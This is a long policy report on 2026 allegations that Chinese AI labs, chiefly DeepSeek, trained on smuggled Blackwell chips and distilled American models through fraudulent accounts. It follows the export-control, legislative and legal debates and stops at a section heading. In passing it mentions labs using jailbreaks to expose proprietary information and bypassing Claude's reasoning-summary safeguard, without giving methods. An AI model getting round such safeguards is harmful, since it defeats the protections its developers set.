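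DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence, because the company rarely answers journalists and had also not responded to questions about OpenAI's memo. The Commerce Department's silence is harder to interpret, since it could reflect an ongoing investigation, a disagreement within the administration, or ordinary reluctance to discuss an anonymous colleague's remarks.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed Blackwells in April, when Senator Jeanne Shaheen told him she had intelligence about exports of top-quality chips to China. "They have not bought any as of today," he replied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. He was referring to US-permitted sales to the Chinese government and state-affiliated companies. His answer is compatible with the official's claim, since permitted sales would not include smuggled chips.

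The claim circulated without new evidence. In March, Senator Cotton's office published a Senate letter that listed it among examples of Nvidia chips reaching China and attributed it to "a U.S. official".

### Two accusations on one Monday

Anthropic's post and the official's statement both date from Monday 23 February, and Anthropic's accusation was probably public first. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) is time-stamped at the equivalent of 1 p.m. in Washington. The early Reuters version in Deccan Herald already describes the official's remark about distillation as "echoing allegations made by OpenAI and Anthropic", so Reuters most likely wrote it after Anthropic had published. But Reuters did not report what time the official spoke, and the conversation could have begun earlier in the day.

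The official combined the two accusations, saying that DeepSeek trained V4 on banned chips and also drew on American models. Anthropic did not mention Blackwells or the official, but it argued in general terms that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, which gave readers a reason to connect the two stories.

The accusations about distillation and chips may support each other less than they appear to. Anthropic's records could show who sent prompts to Claude, but not which chips DeepSeek used for training. The official's remark about distillation adds little to Anthropic's case if the official heard that claim from Anthropic and OpenAI.

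No source shows that Anthropic and the official coordinated. The closest link is that Anthropic was sharing indicators with unnamed authorities, so some officials may have known of its findings before the public did. Sharing evidence with them does not mean agreeing on a publication date.

The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* offered another explanation, interpreting the leaks and the companies' complaints as signs that DeepSeek was about to release a strong, cheap model. This is commentary, but it shows how the two accusations could have arrived together without coordination. People in Washington and San Francisco expected V4 within days, and anyone who wanted to influence its public reception had reason to speak before it came out.

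H200 shipments were stalled that week, and Congress held a hearing on enforcement of export controls. According to New Kerala, officials at the hearing acknowledged that smugglers were moving advanced American chips overseas. The White House adviser David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that selling chips to China discourages Huawei and other Chinese rivals from trying harder to catch up. Opponents of the sales feared that the chips would help China's military.

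An official who opposed H200 sales would have had an obvious motive to tell Reuters about DeepSeek's Blackwells, but a supporter could have had one too, because Chinese companies that can legally buy H200s have less need to smuggle chips. When Reuters asked how the news would affect the decision on whether DeepSeek could buy H200s, the official declined to comment.

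## The case that both claims call for tighter controls

DeepSeek's success had been awkward for supporters of export controls. It released R1 a little over two years after the United States began restricting AI chips, and many people took that as evidence that the controls do not work. The accusations of February 2026 gave supporters of the controls an answer, which has four steps:

1. Chinese laboratories progressed quickly while the United States was restricting their chips, which looked like proof that the controls fail.
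2. That progress drew on banned Nvidia chips and on the outputs of American models.
3. It therefore does not show that Chinese laboratories can do without either.
4. The United States should therefore close both routes, by tightening the chip controls and by stopping distillation.

The third step follows only if the laboratories needed the chips and the outputs. A company may train on Blackwells because they are faster, even though older chips could do the same work. V3's cluster, for example, could have completed V4-Pro's main training phase in a little over five months.

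The official's claim about Blackwells concerns V4, but DeepSeek's reputation for overcoming the controls comes from V3 and R1, so the chips cannot explain that reputation. For those two models, the argument depends on OpenAI's older allegation of distillation. The fourth step also assumes that Washington can close both routes without unacceptable downsides, which critics of the controls dispute.

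### Anthropic's version

Anthropic made most of this argument in its post of 23 February. It argued that the laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and that people who cannot see the distillation mistake those advances for evidence that innovation can defeat export controls.

It then linked the complaint about fraudulent accounts to chips by adding its own premise, that extraction at scale "requires access to advanced chips". If so, the controls limit both how much a laboratory can train on its own and how much it can learn from Claude.

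The premise is weak for the simplest kind of distillation. Sending prompts takes the laboratory almost no computing power, because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic and its cloud providers control. The laboratory needs its own chips only to train the student model on the replies. If each of the 16.55 million exchanges came to 10,000 tokens, DeepSeek's H800 cluster could train on all of them in about 15 hours at V3's training speed, or in about six days if they were ten times as long. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would take about eight minutes at the shorter length.

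The argument that distillers need many good chips is much stronger for reinforcement learning than for copying Claude's answers. Anthropic says that distillers also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for this kind of training. The student model then makes many attempts at each task, running on the laboratory's own chips. The student must also be capable to begin with, which takes more chips. V4-Pro's main training phase, for example, covered 33 trillion tokens. A laboratory therefore needs many good chips to build a leading model with Claude's help, but it uses few of them to copy Claude's answers.

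Anthropic also wrote that distillation lets foreign laboratories close the gap "through other means", which treats American models' answers as a substitute for chips. Both statements can be true, since the answers can save a laboratory experiments and expert-written examples without removing the need to train. Chip controls already restrain distillation if it needs chips, but if answers replace chips, laboratories can get around those controls, and the government must also act against the fraudulent accounts.

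FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the research institute FDD, took the first view in June, arguing that China gets around the chip controls by distilling American models "instead of training its own". That overstates the point, because distillation still requires training a model.

### McGuire and Khan on the H200

Chris McGuire and Saif Khan, who both worked at the National Security Council under President Biden, used the claim that DeepSeek trained on banned Blackwell chips to argue against H200 sales to China, which the January rule had made possible.

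McGuire told Reuters that the United States cannot expect companies that break its export controls to comply with the conditions of a chip licence. Some of the H200 conditions depend on the buyer's honesty, especially customer screening and the list of remote users. The exporter may know about those users only from the buyer. The laboratory test and the volume cap do not depend on the buyer's honesty, but they do not control how the buyer uses the chips afterwards.

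McGuire's premise is that DeepSeek knowingly broke the rules and that other Chinese buyers would do the same. If DeepSeek had rented its Blackwells abroad, the argument would be much weaker. Other buyers may also be more cautious than DeepSeek, because a company with large foreign sales, such as ByteDance, probably has more to lose from American penalties.

Khan argued that if Chinese laboratories rely on smuggled Blackwells, China's own chipmakers must be falling far short of demand, and H200 sales would relieve the shortage.

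This depends on the smuggling being a response to a shortage. A laboratory with plenty of ordinary chips might still smuggle Blackwells because they are better than anything it can buy legally. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek turned to Nvidia after poor results with Chinese chips, which suggests that quality was at least part of the problem. H200s would probably help in either case, since they are more powerful than the H800s DeepSeek used to train V3.

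Khan's argument would still hold if DeepSeek had rented its Blackwells lawfully, because renting could also show that it lacked good chips at home, but McGuire's would not. Neither argument depends on the distillation claim, so someone who doubts Anthropic's figures could still accept both. Supporters of H200 sales can accept Khan's premise but draw the opposite conclusion, that lawful sales would reduce demand for smuggled chips.

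### The House hearing of 16 April

In April, Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China covered both subjects in a report called *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, published on the day of a hearing on how China acquires American AI technology. In its summary of the findings, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), the committee concluded that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips, smuggles restricted ones, and extracts capabilities from American developers "through industrial-scale fraud". It also found that China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite the restrictions.

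The committee highlighted four bills:

- The MATCH Act would have the government seek matching restrictions from American allies, then close any remaining gaps on its own.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would require export licences for advanced AI chips going to countries of concern.
- The SCALE Act would set export limits according to China's own production capacity.
- The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security restrict cloud access to chips as it restricts exports.

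The SCALE Act comes close to putting Khan's reasoning into law, since it is meant to stop China from importing advanced chips it cannot yet make in quantity. The committee had described two routes, but the four bills it highlighted are about hardware, and none deals with fraudulent accounts.

Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, argued at the hearing that China's weaknesses in capital, talent and semiconductors force it to compete increasingly by illegitimate means. By that argument, Chinese companies distil American models partly because they lack chips.

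To support the claim that Chinese progress depends on distillation, Mahmood also cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. He said independent innovation would be unlikely to produce such a steady gap, whereas distillation naturally would. But other factors could explain a steady gap. Chinese laboratories read American research and may need several months to reproduce it, and a lasting shortage of chips could also keep them a fairly constant distance behind. Mahmood acknowledged that it is "hard to estimate" how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

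### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, had introduced a bill on distillation the day before the hearing, with Moolenaar as cosponsor. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that forbid such training. The bill exempts training that the model's owner permits, and it does not mention chips or name any company.

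The bill as introduced sets these duties:

| Deadline after enactment | Duty | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | Determine which foreign entities have carried out attacks or supplied fraudulent accounts | Secretary of State |
| 210 days | Report to Congress, with annual updates for three years | Secretary of Commerce |
| 210 days | Publish advice on detecting and preventing attacks | Secretary of Commerce |
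| 210 days | Vote on adding attackers and their suppliers to the Entity List | An interagency committee |
| None | Keep a public list of attackers | Secretary of State |
| None, and optional | Freeze attackers' assets within American reach | The President |

The bill's test for a distiller's purpose closely resembles the signs described in Anthropic's post, although the bill does not cite it. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordination of many accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic had used that last sign as evidence against MiniMax. The bill also covers foreign suppliers of fraudulent accounts, such as the reseller networks in Anthropic's post.

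The bill connects to chips through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. If the department listed a laboratory for distillation, the laboratory could also lose lawful access to chips. Huizenga made a looser connection in WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*, saying that stealing technology is how China gets around many legal requirements about what can be shipped there.

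The required vote would cover only attacks that take place after the government finishes its first assessment, so the campaigns Anthropic described in February would not trigger it, however good the evidence. The public list covers only attacks from the past year. The President's optional power to freeze assets does cover earlier attackers.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports government action, gives a different reason for valuing the assessment. It argues that distillation must be useful to the Chinese laboratories, given the scale and persistence of the campaigns, but that "the public record does not yet show how central it is" to any particular laboratory. The second step of the combined argument lacks this evidence, which the bill would require officials to help provide.

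The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing computer fraud and trade secret laws are probably not enough to stop large-scale, state-backed extraction. But it also recommends changing the bill to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's page about the bill (2026). In June, Huizenga tried to add the measure to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes almost every year. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) moved the assessment and the public list from the State Department to Commerce but kept the limit on the Entity List vote.

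The amendment does not appear to have reached the House floor. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments to the defence bill, includes one from Huizenga on transferring missile technology to Britain and Australia. The House passed the defence bill 219 to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate was stalled on its own version, according to MeriTalk.

H.R. 8283 had apparently not passed either chamber by early December 2026. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers approve it first, alone or as part of another bill.

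### The White House memorandum

On 23 April, the day after the committee's vote, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal departments and agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He wrote that the government had information indicating "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly based in China, to distil leading American models. According to Kratsios, they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) to expose proprietary information.

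Asia Times quotes Kratsios as writing that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but he argued that they can still appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. His argument supports the view that Chinese progress is partly an illusion, but it also means that distillation alone would not let a laboratory catch up. ASIS International quotes a further charge that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols" and undo the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

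The memorandum commits the administration to four things:

- sharing information with American AI companies about the tactics and actors involved;
- helping those companies coordinate with each other;
- developing best practices for defence with them;
- exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

None of these is a penalty, and "exploring" measures does not commit the government to adopting any. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls on the White House to state publicly which legal powers it intends to use and how it plans to enforce them. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some information through an industry body, but that uncertainty about antitrust law limits what they share about distillation.

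The evidence behind the memorandum is not public. Defense One notes that Kratsios named no company. His "tens of thousands" of accounts is consistent with Anthropic's figure of 24,000, but he did not say whether he had a separate source. The government may have had its own intelligence, but it may also have been relying largely on what the companies had told it. Just Security described the debate at that stage as "based on corporate disclosures by the targeted labs".

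The next day, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about alleged extraction by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies named in Anthropic's February post. It also reportedly sent a formal message to Beijing. The Next Web noted that President Trump and President Xi were due to meet on 14 May, which gave the administration a reason to raise the issue then and perhaps also not to impose penalties yet.

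By the end of April, policymakers in Washington were mostly treating the two February claims separately. Mahmood cited the February disclosures by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the State Department reportedly repeated Anthropic's list of companies. Huizenga's bill and Kratsios's commitments dealt with distillation without citing the February accusations or proposing new limits on chips. The House committee on China treated chips and models together, but the bills it highlighted covered only chips and equipment. IAPS proposed directly linking the two issues, recommending that the Commerce Department consider the risk of distillers using American chips remotely in other countries.

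### Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot

Kratsios brought the two claims together again on 22 July, when he accused Moonshot in a post on X of using both restricted Nvidia chips and American models' outputs to build Kimi K3. Moonshot had released the open-weight model, which has 2.8 trillion weights, the week before.

ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes much of the post. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model through a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He distinguished legitimate distillation, which he called fair, from the covert theft of American technology. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for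 comment.

This accusation was more precise than the official's in February. Kratsios gave his name and identified the chip and a country, so investigators and journalists had something specific to check. Unlike the claim about a data centre in Inner Mongolia, the claim about Thailand also raised the question of what Chinese companies may do with chips abroad. Trump officials had already been examining whether exporters used a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

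But Kratsios, too, presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, as Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, and outside experts quickly disputed his claim. Anthropic's September disclosure supports him only in part, because it describes heavy use by Moonshot of Claude Opus rather than Fable.

Chow describes limits on access to American models and chip export controls as two pillars of Washington's effort to keep its lead. Kratsios accused Moonshot of getting around both, but only the chip controls are federal rules. H.R. 8283 would narrow that difference by adding government penalties for some breaches of a company's terms.

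### Measures against distillation since the summer

Companies had begun to defend themselves before the government acted. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes distillers had most often used to open fraudulent accounts. It was also building systems to detect prompts that draw out Claude's reasoning, and developing ways to make Claude's replies less useful for distillation without harming ordinary customers. Its larger counts in September suggest that these steps did not stop distillation, though better detection would also raise the counts.

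The government's main step was the joint advisory of September, in which three federal agencies accused specific companies, including DeepSeek. NSTM-4 had named no companies. The agencies called the companies' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). An advisory can help American companies recognise an attack, but it does not penalise the attacker.

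In October, members of both parties proposed another mainly defensive bill, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidance on countering foreign distillation. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that one sponsor argued that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

The firmest official statement of the combined argument's second step came in November, from the House committees on homeland security and on China. They had opened a joint investigation on 29 April into the growing American use of models from the People's Republic of China (PRC). In their report, they found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

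The committees had gathered documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Evidence from such companies can show how Americans use Chinese models, but not how Chinese laboratories trained them. The committees presumably relied on classified briefings, consultations with American AI developers and government work such as the September advisory for evidence about training. Some of that evidence may be in the report's classified annex.

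The committees recommended penalizing illicit extraction. The most obvious way is to add the laboratories to the Entity List, which Hansen called for in the same month. But listing may not be enough. Zhipu is already on the list, yet Anthropic accused it of distilling Claude in June and July.

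## The case against tighter controls and against the accusers

A person can believe both February claims and still oppose tighter controls. The White House adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, defended chip sales with an argument that does not depend on how DeepSeek trained V4. The Chinese government and Chinese scholars attacked the accusations, while other critics attacked the companies making them.

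### Selling chips to hold back Huawei

In February, Sacks and Huang argued that chip sales reduce Huawei's incentive to catch up. By this reasoning, a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia has less need to buy from Huawei, which then earns less to spend on its next design. A ban would give Huawei those customers before its chips are as good as Nvidia's.

Software is the other part of the argument. Developers tune their code to the chips they use, and switching chips takes work, as DeepSeek reportedly found when it adapted its training software to Huawei's Ascend processors. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, the tools and models they build will keep running best on American hardware.

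Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026). *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accepted that national security comes before commercial interests but wanted "extremely selective" controls. In his view, broad controls push other countries to build their own technology and cost American companies the revenue that pays for research.

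Some market figures fit this view. Mills estimates that Nvidia's share of China's market for AI server chips fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese makers held 41%. In September 2026 Huawei said its next AI chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, according to The Straits Times. But the Chinese government also wanted a domestic chip industry for its own reasons, so the figures can't show how much of Huawei's growth the American controls caused.

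Saif Khan's February argument against H200 sales, which was based on a chip shortage in China, also answers Sacks and Huang. If Chinese companies want more chips than Chinese factories can make, Huawei sells everything it produces whether or not Nvidia is in the market. H200 sales would then add to China's computing power without taking customers from Huawei. They would hurt Huawei only once buyers had enough chips to choose between suppliers.

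There is some evidence that demand for Nvidia's chips remains strong. Reuters found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects built around Nvidia's restricted processors, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). That could reflect a shortage or a preference for better chips, and a preference would help Huang's case.

The software argument may be getting weaker. If AI coding tools have made switching chips as quick as the analyst Ben Bajarin believes, using Nvidia's chips now makes a developer much less dependent on them later than it used to.

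### What became of the H200 sales

The Trump administration largely followed Sacks and Huang's advice on the H200. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence records for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips. The records cover December 2025 to May 2026, so the approvals began before the February accusations and continued after them. The table combines those records with later Reuters reporting.

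| Stage | Number of chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship | over 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Commerce Department approved | over 879,000 | Nvidia and AMD, same period |
| Nvidia's part of the approvals | almost 580,000 | Same period |
| In storage in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | H200s, November 2026 |
| Obtained by several large Chinese internet companies | about 10,000 each | H200s, by November 2026 |

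The department approved about a quarter of the chips that companies had asked to ship. The totals for requests and approvals come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), and Nvidia's share comes from Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), which quotes the Washington Post. An approval only permits a shipment, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped".

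In May, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s but that none had received any. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

By then Beijing was the larger obstacle. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences, but most of the chips Washington had allowed each company had to stay outside mainland China. The stock waiting in Hong Kong in November was about as large as the total number of Nvidia chips Washington had approved by May. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that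 Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones.

American terms also complicated shipments by requiring the chips to pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan to China, so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff.

Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned that month, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. The day before her announcement, the US government had issued rules barring advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, so official policy was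 also moving away from Huang's position.

Beijing's reluctance is a problem for Sacks and Huang's argument, because Nvidia cannot keep Chinese developers on American chips if their own government blocks the imports. It does not refute the argument, because Beijing may have concluded from four years of changing American rules that Nvidia is an unreliable supplier, in which case the controls caused part of the reluctance. Opponents of the sales also have little evidence from the year for the harm they predicted, because so few H200s arrived.

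Their objections in November mostly concerned who had received approval. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports approvals for four such companies, with 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. These make up 31% of the approvals, so McGuire's percentage is right, but it describes licences rather than deliveries.

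The Commerce Department answered that its January rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Other reports raise doubts about how carefully the department applied them. Three people said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Mills, summarising a New York Times investigation, writes that the department approved a licence for New Matrix, a company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist. Someone who agrees with Huang about Huawei could still object to that licence.

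### China's charge that the accusations are political

Beijing's official statements, such as its embassy's complaint in February about politicising trade, have been short. In November China called claims that a Chinese spy had targeted Huang "purely unsubstantiated" and a pretext for "technology blockades", according to *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* (Ng, 2026). That statement follows the same reasoning, that Washington makes accusations to justify more controls, although it was not about distillation.

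Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), published on 20 May, makes a much fuller argument. It starts with the history of distillation, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues formally introduced in 2015. Developers everywhere now train models on text written by stronger models. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early American models, were trained on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models. According to the paper, Americans call the same practice theft when Chinese companies do it.

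The analysis then describes the American response as a coordinated campaign. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the distillation bill in the same package as the MATCH Act and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. A Senate committee held a hearing that day on Chinese theft of American innovation, and the White House memorandum followed the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also begun sharing information about distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, a body they founded with Microsoft in 2023 to work on safety. The Fudan analysts argue that these steps turn a technical practice into a security issue so that Washington can extend its controls from chips to models and algorithms.

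Critics have good grounds for linking the accusations to policy. Anthropic used its post to argue for chip controls, and Congress took up distillation and chips together. But lawmakers and companies would also coordinate if the accusations were true, so the coordination does not establish whether they are.

The accusers reply that they object to how Chinese laboratories obtained the outputs, not to distillation itself. Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method", and the White House memorandum accepts that some distillation is legitimate. Alpaca and Vicuna were university research projects whose developers said openly what they had done, whereas Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

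Another of Fudan's examples fits its argument badly. In March developers discovered that Composer 2, a coding model from the American company behind Cursor, was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company had not mentioned this when it presented the model, and its co-founder Aman Sanger admitted it only after the discovery. Fudan's analysts cite this as evidence that American companies distil Chinese models too. But Cursor started from weights that Moonshot had published for others to use and trained them further, so it did not need false accounts to get the model.

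The charge of double standards is stronger on access than on training. An American start-up can sign up and use Claude for most purposes, but a Chinese laboratory cannot legitimately become a customer. Anthropic's terms forbid all customers from using Claude's replies to build a competing model.

The Fudan analysis mainly argues that distillation cannot replace the independent innovation behind Chinese models. Yet it also predicts that the American measures may raise the cost of late-stage training and leave "a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data". This is in effect a concession, because Chinese developers would hardly face such a gap unless some of them were using American models' outputs.

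### Doubts about the accusers

Anthropic's accusation drew mockery within a day. In September 2025 the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their work from pirate libraries. It also faced a case over scraping content from Reddit. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a Reddit user: "How the turn tables." Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, wrote, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??"

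These critics have good reason to find Anthropic's indignation hard to take, but how Anthropic obtained books has no bearing on who was behind the accounts it blocked.

The companies' commercial interest is more relevant. Fudan's analysts point out that a leading American developer may spend billions of dollars on one training run, and that this investment loses value if a rival gets similar results cheaply. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens of V4-Pro's output, well below the price of comparable American models. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore gain from restrictions on DeepSeek even if it had never used their models.

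Anthropic's claims deserve less confidence because it has a stake in the matter and nobody else saw what happened, but that doesn't make them false. Some details also make fabrication less likely. Anthropic attributed only about 1% of the February exchanges to DeepSeek, the rival its audience knew best, and a company inventing numbers to impress people would probably have chosen a bigger one. It also said it was sharing technical indicators with competitors and government agencies, who could have caught a crude fabrication.

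Self-interest is more likely to have shaped how Anthropic presented its findings than the account records behind them. Anthropic called the campaigns "attacks", treated them as a national security threat and concluded that chip controls should stay. These choices all suit the company, and readers can reject any of them while accepting the records. Nvidia's statements about smuggling need the same care.

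The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, conflated these questions in June, after Anthropic accused Alibaba. The title of its article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), disputes the facts, but its expert, Tian Feng, mostly talks about motive. He attributes the claims to "technological hegemony anxiety" and calls them an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September of buying saved Claude conversations. His past job, like Anthropic's interests, is a reason to check the claims but doesn't prove them wrong.

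The complaint that outsiders cannot examine the evidence bears most directly on whether the claims are true. It applies both to Anthropic's unpublished account records and to the anonymous official's claim about Blackwells. Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba became public through a letter that Reuters had seen, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Readers have good reason to withhold judgement on details such as the exact number of exchanges, but missing evidence does not count in DeepSeek's favour. Anthropic could answer much of this objection by letting an independent auditor inspect its records confidentially.

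### What a court would have to decide

Calling distillation theft implies that the law is settled, which it is not. Fudan's analysts note that there is no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes the competitor's intellectual property. Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against the three laboratories when Lichtenberg wrote on 24 February, and Caixin's specialist noted that the American companies had still not sued by September. Several kinds of law could apply, each to part of the alleged conduct.

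**Breach of contract** is the most straightforward claim. Anyone who opens a Claude account agrees to Anthropic's terms, which forbid using the replies to train a competing model. Anthropic would have to show that DeepSeek, or someone acting for it, agreed to those terms. That could be difficult if a reseller opened the account, because the reseller was the one who agreed. Anthropic would also have to prove how much the breach cost it, then collect damages from a company in Hangzhou.

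Copyright law applies less well to distillation. American copyright protects the work of human authors, so text that Claude writes by itself probably has no copyright owner. Human programmers wrote the code that runs Claude, but a distiller never sees that code.

Even if copyright protected the replies, DeepSeek could plead fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It could cite the authors' case against Anthropic, in which a California court ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but let the claims about pirated copies proceed. An American AI company that sued distillers for copyright infringement would risk weakening a defence it needs for its own training data. The ruling also gives the accusers some support, because the court considered how Anthropic got the books separately from how it used them. Anthropic makes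 a similar distinction when it accepts distillation but objects to fraudulent accounts.

**Trade secret law** protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids acquiring that information by improper means such as misrepresentation, but it allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works. Anthropic could argue that using false accounts is misrepresentation, and DeepSeek could reply that sending questions to a model is reverse engineering.

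Anthropic would also have to identify a secret. Claude's answers are hard to call secret because any paying customer can get similar ones. Claude's full reasoning is a better candidate because Anthropic deliberately shows customers only a summary. Anthropic's September allegation that DeepSeek bypassed this safeguard could therefore matter more in court than the 12.1 million exchanges.

**Fraud and computer crime laws** cover deception and unauthorised access, so they best fit Anthropic's account of disguised customers. But they would punish only how a laboratory gained access, not the training that followed. A laboratory that bought saved conversations from a reseller might not have deceived Anthropic. Prosecutors would also need to link particular people to particular accounts. Anthropic says it has done this but has not shown it publicly.

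These gaps help explain the interest in new legislation. Huizenga's bill would let the government act against foreign distillers based on its own assessment, without a court first having to decide who owns a model's answers.

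## Was DeepSeek V4 made on Blackwell chips?

DeepSeek disclosed much less about V4's chips than it had about V3's. Unemployment Labs lists no hardware disclosure for either version of V4. DeepSeek published V4's size and how much text it was trained on, which is enough to estimate the computation but not to identify the chips.

DeepSeek's disclosures about Huawei are less clear. The company reportedly said it had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend processors, but *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found no statement of this in DeepSeek's technical reports or its model cards, the descriptions published with model weights. Both accounts can be right, because DeepSeek could have mentioned Ascend only in an announcement. The paper notes that some hardware information appears only in Chinese-language announcements. It also cites reports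 that DeepSeek used a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips for V4.

Such gaps are common. Ríos and colleagues examined about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of them. DeepSeek's silence is therefore weak evidence of concealment, though a laboratory using banned chips would have an obvious reason to stop naming its chips.

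Until November, outsiders had only the word of unnamed people on whether DeepSeek had trained V4 on Blackwells, as the American official claimed. On 12 November the researcher Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' analysis of V4's weights. He found that V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash both carry a pattern that Blackwell chips leave when they generate a model's starting values.

### How a chip leaves a pattern in a model

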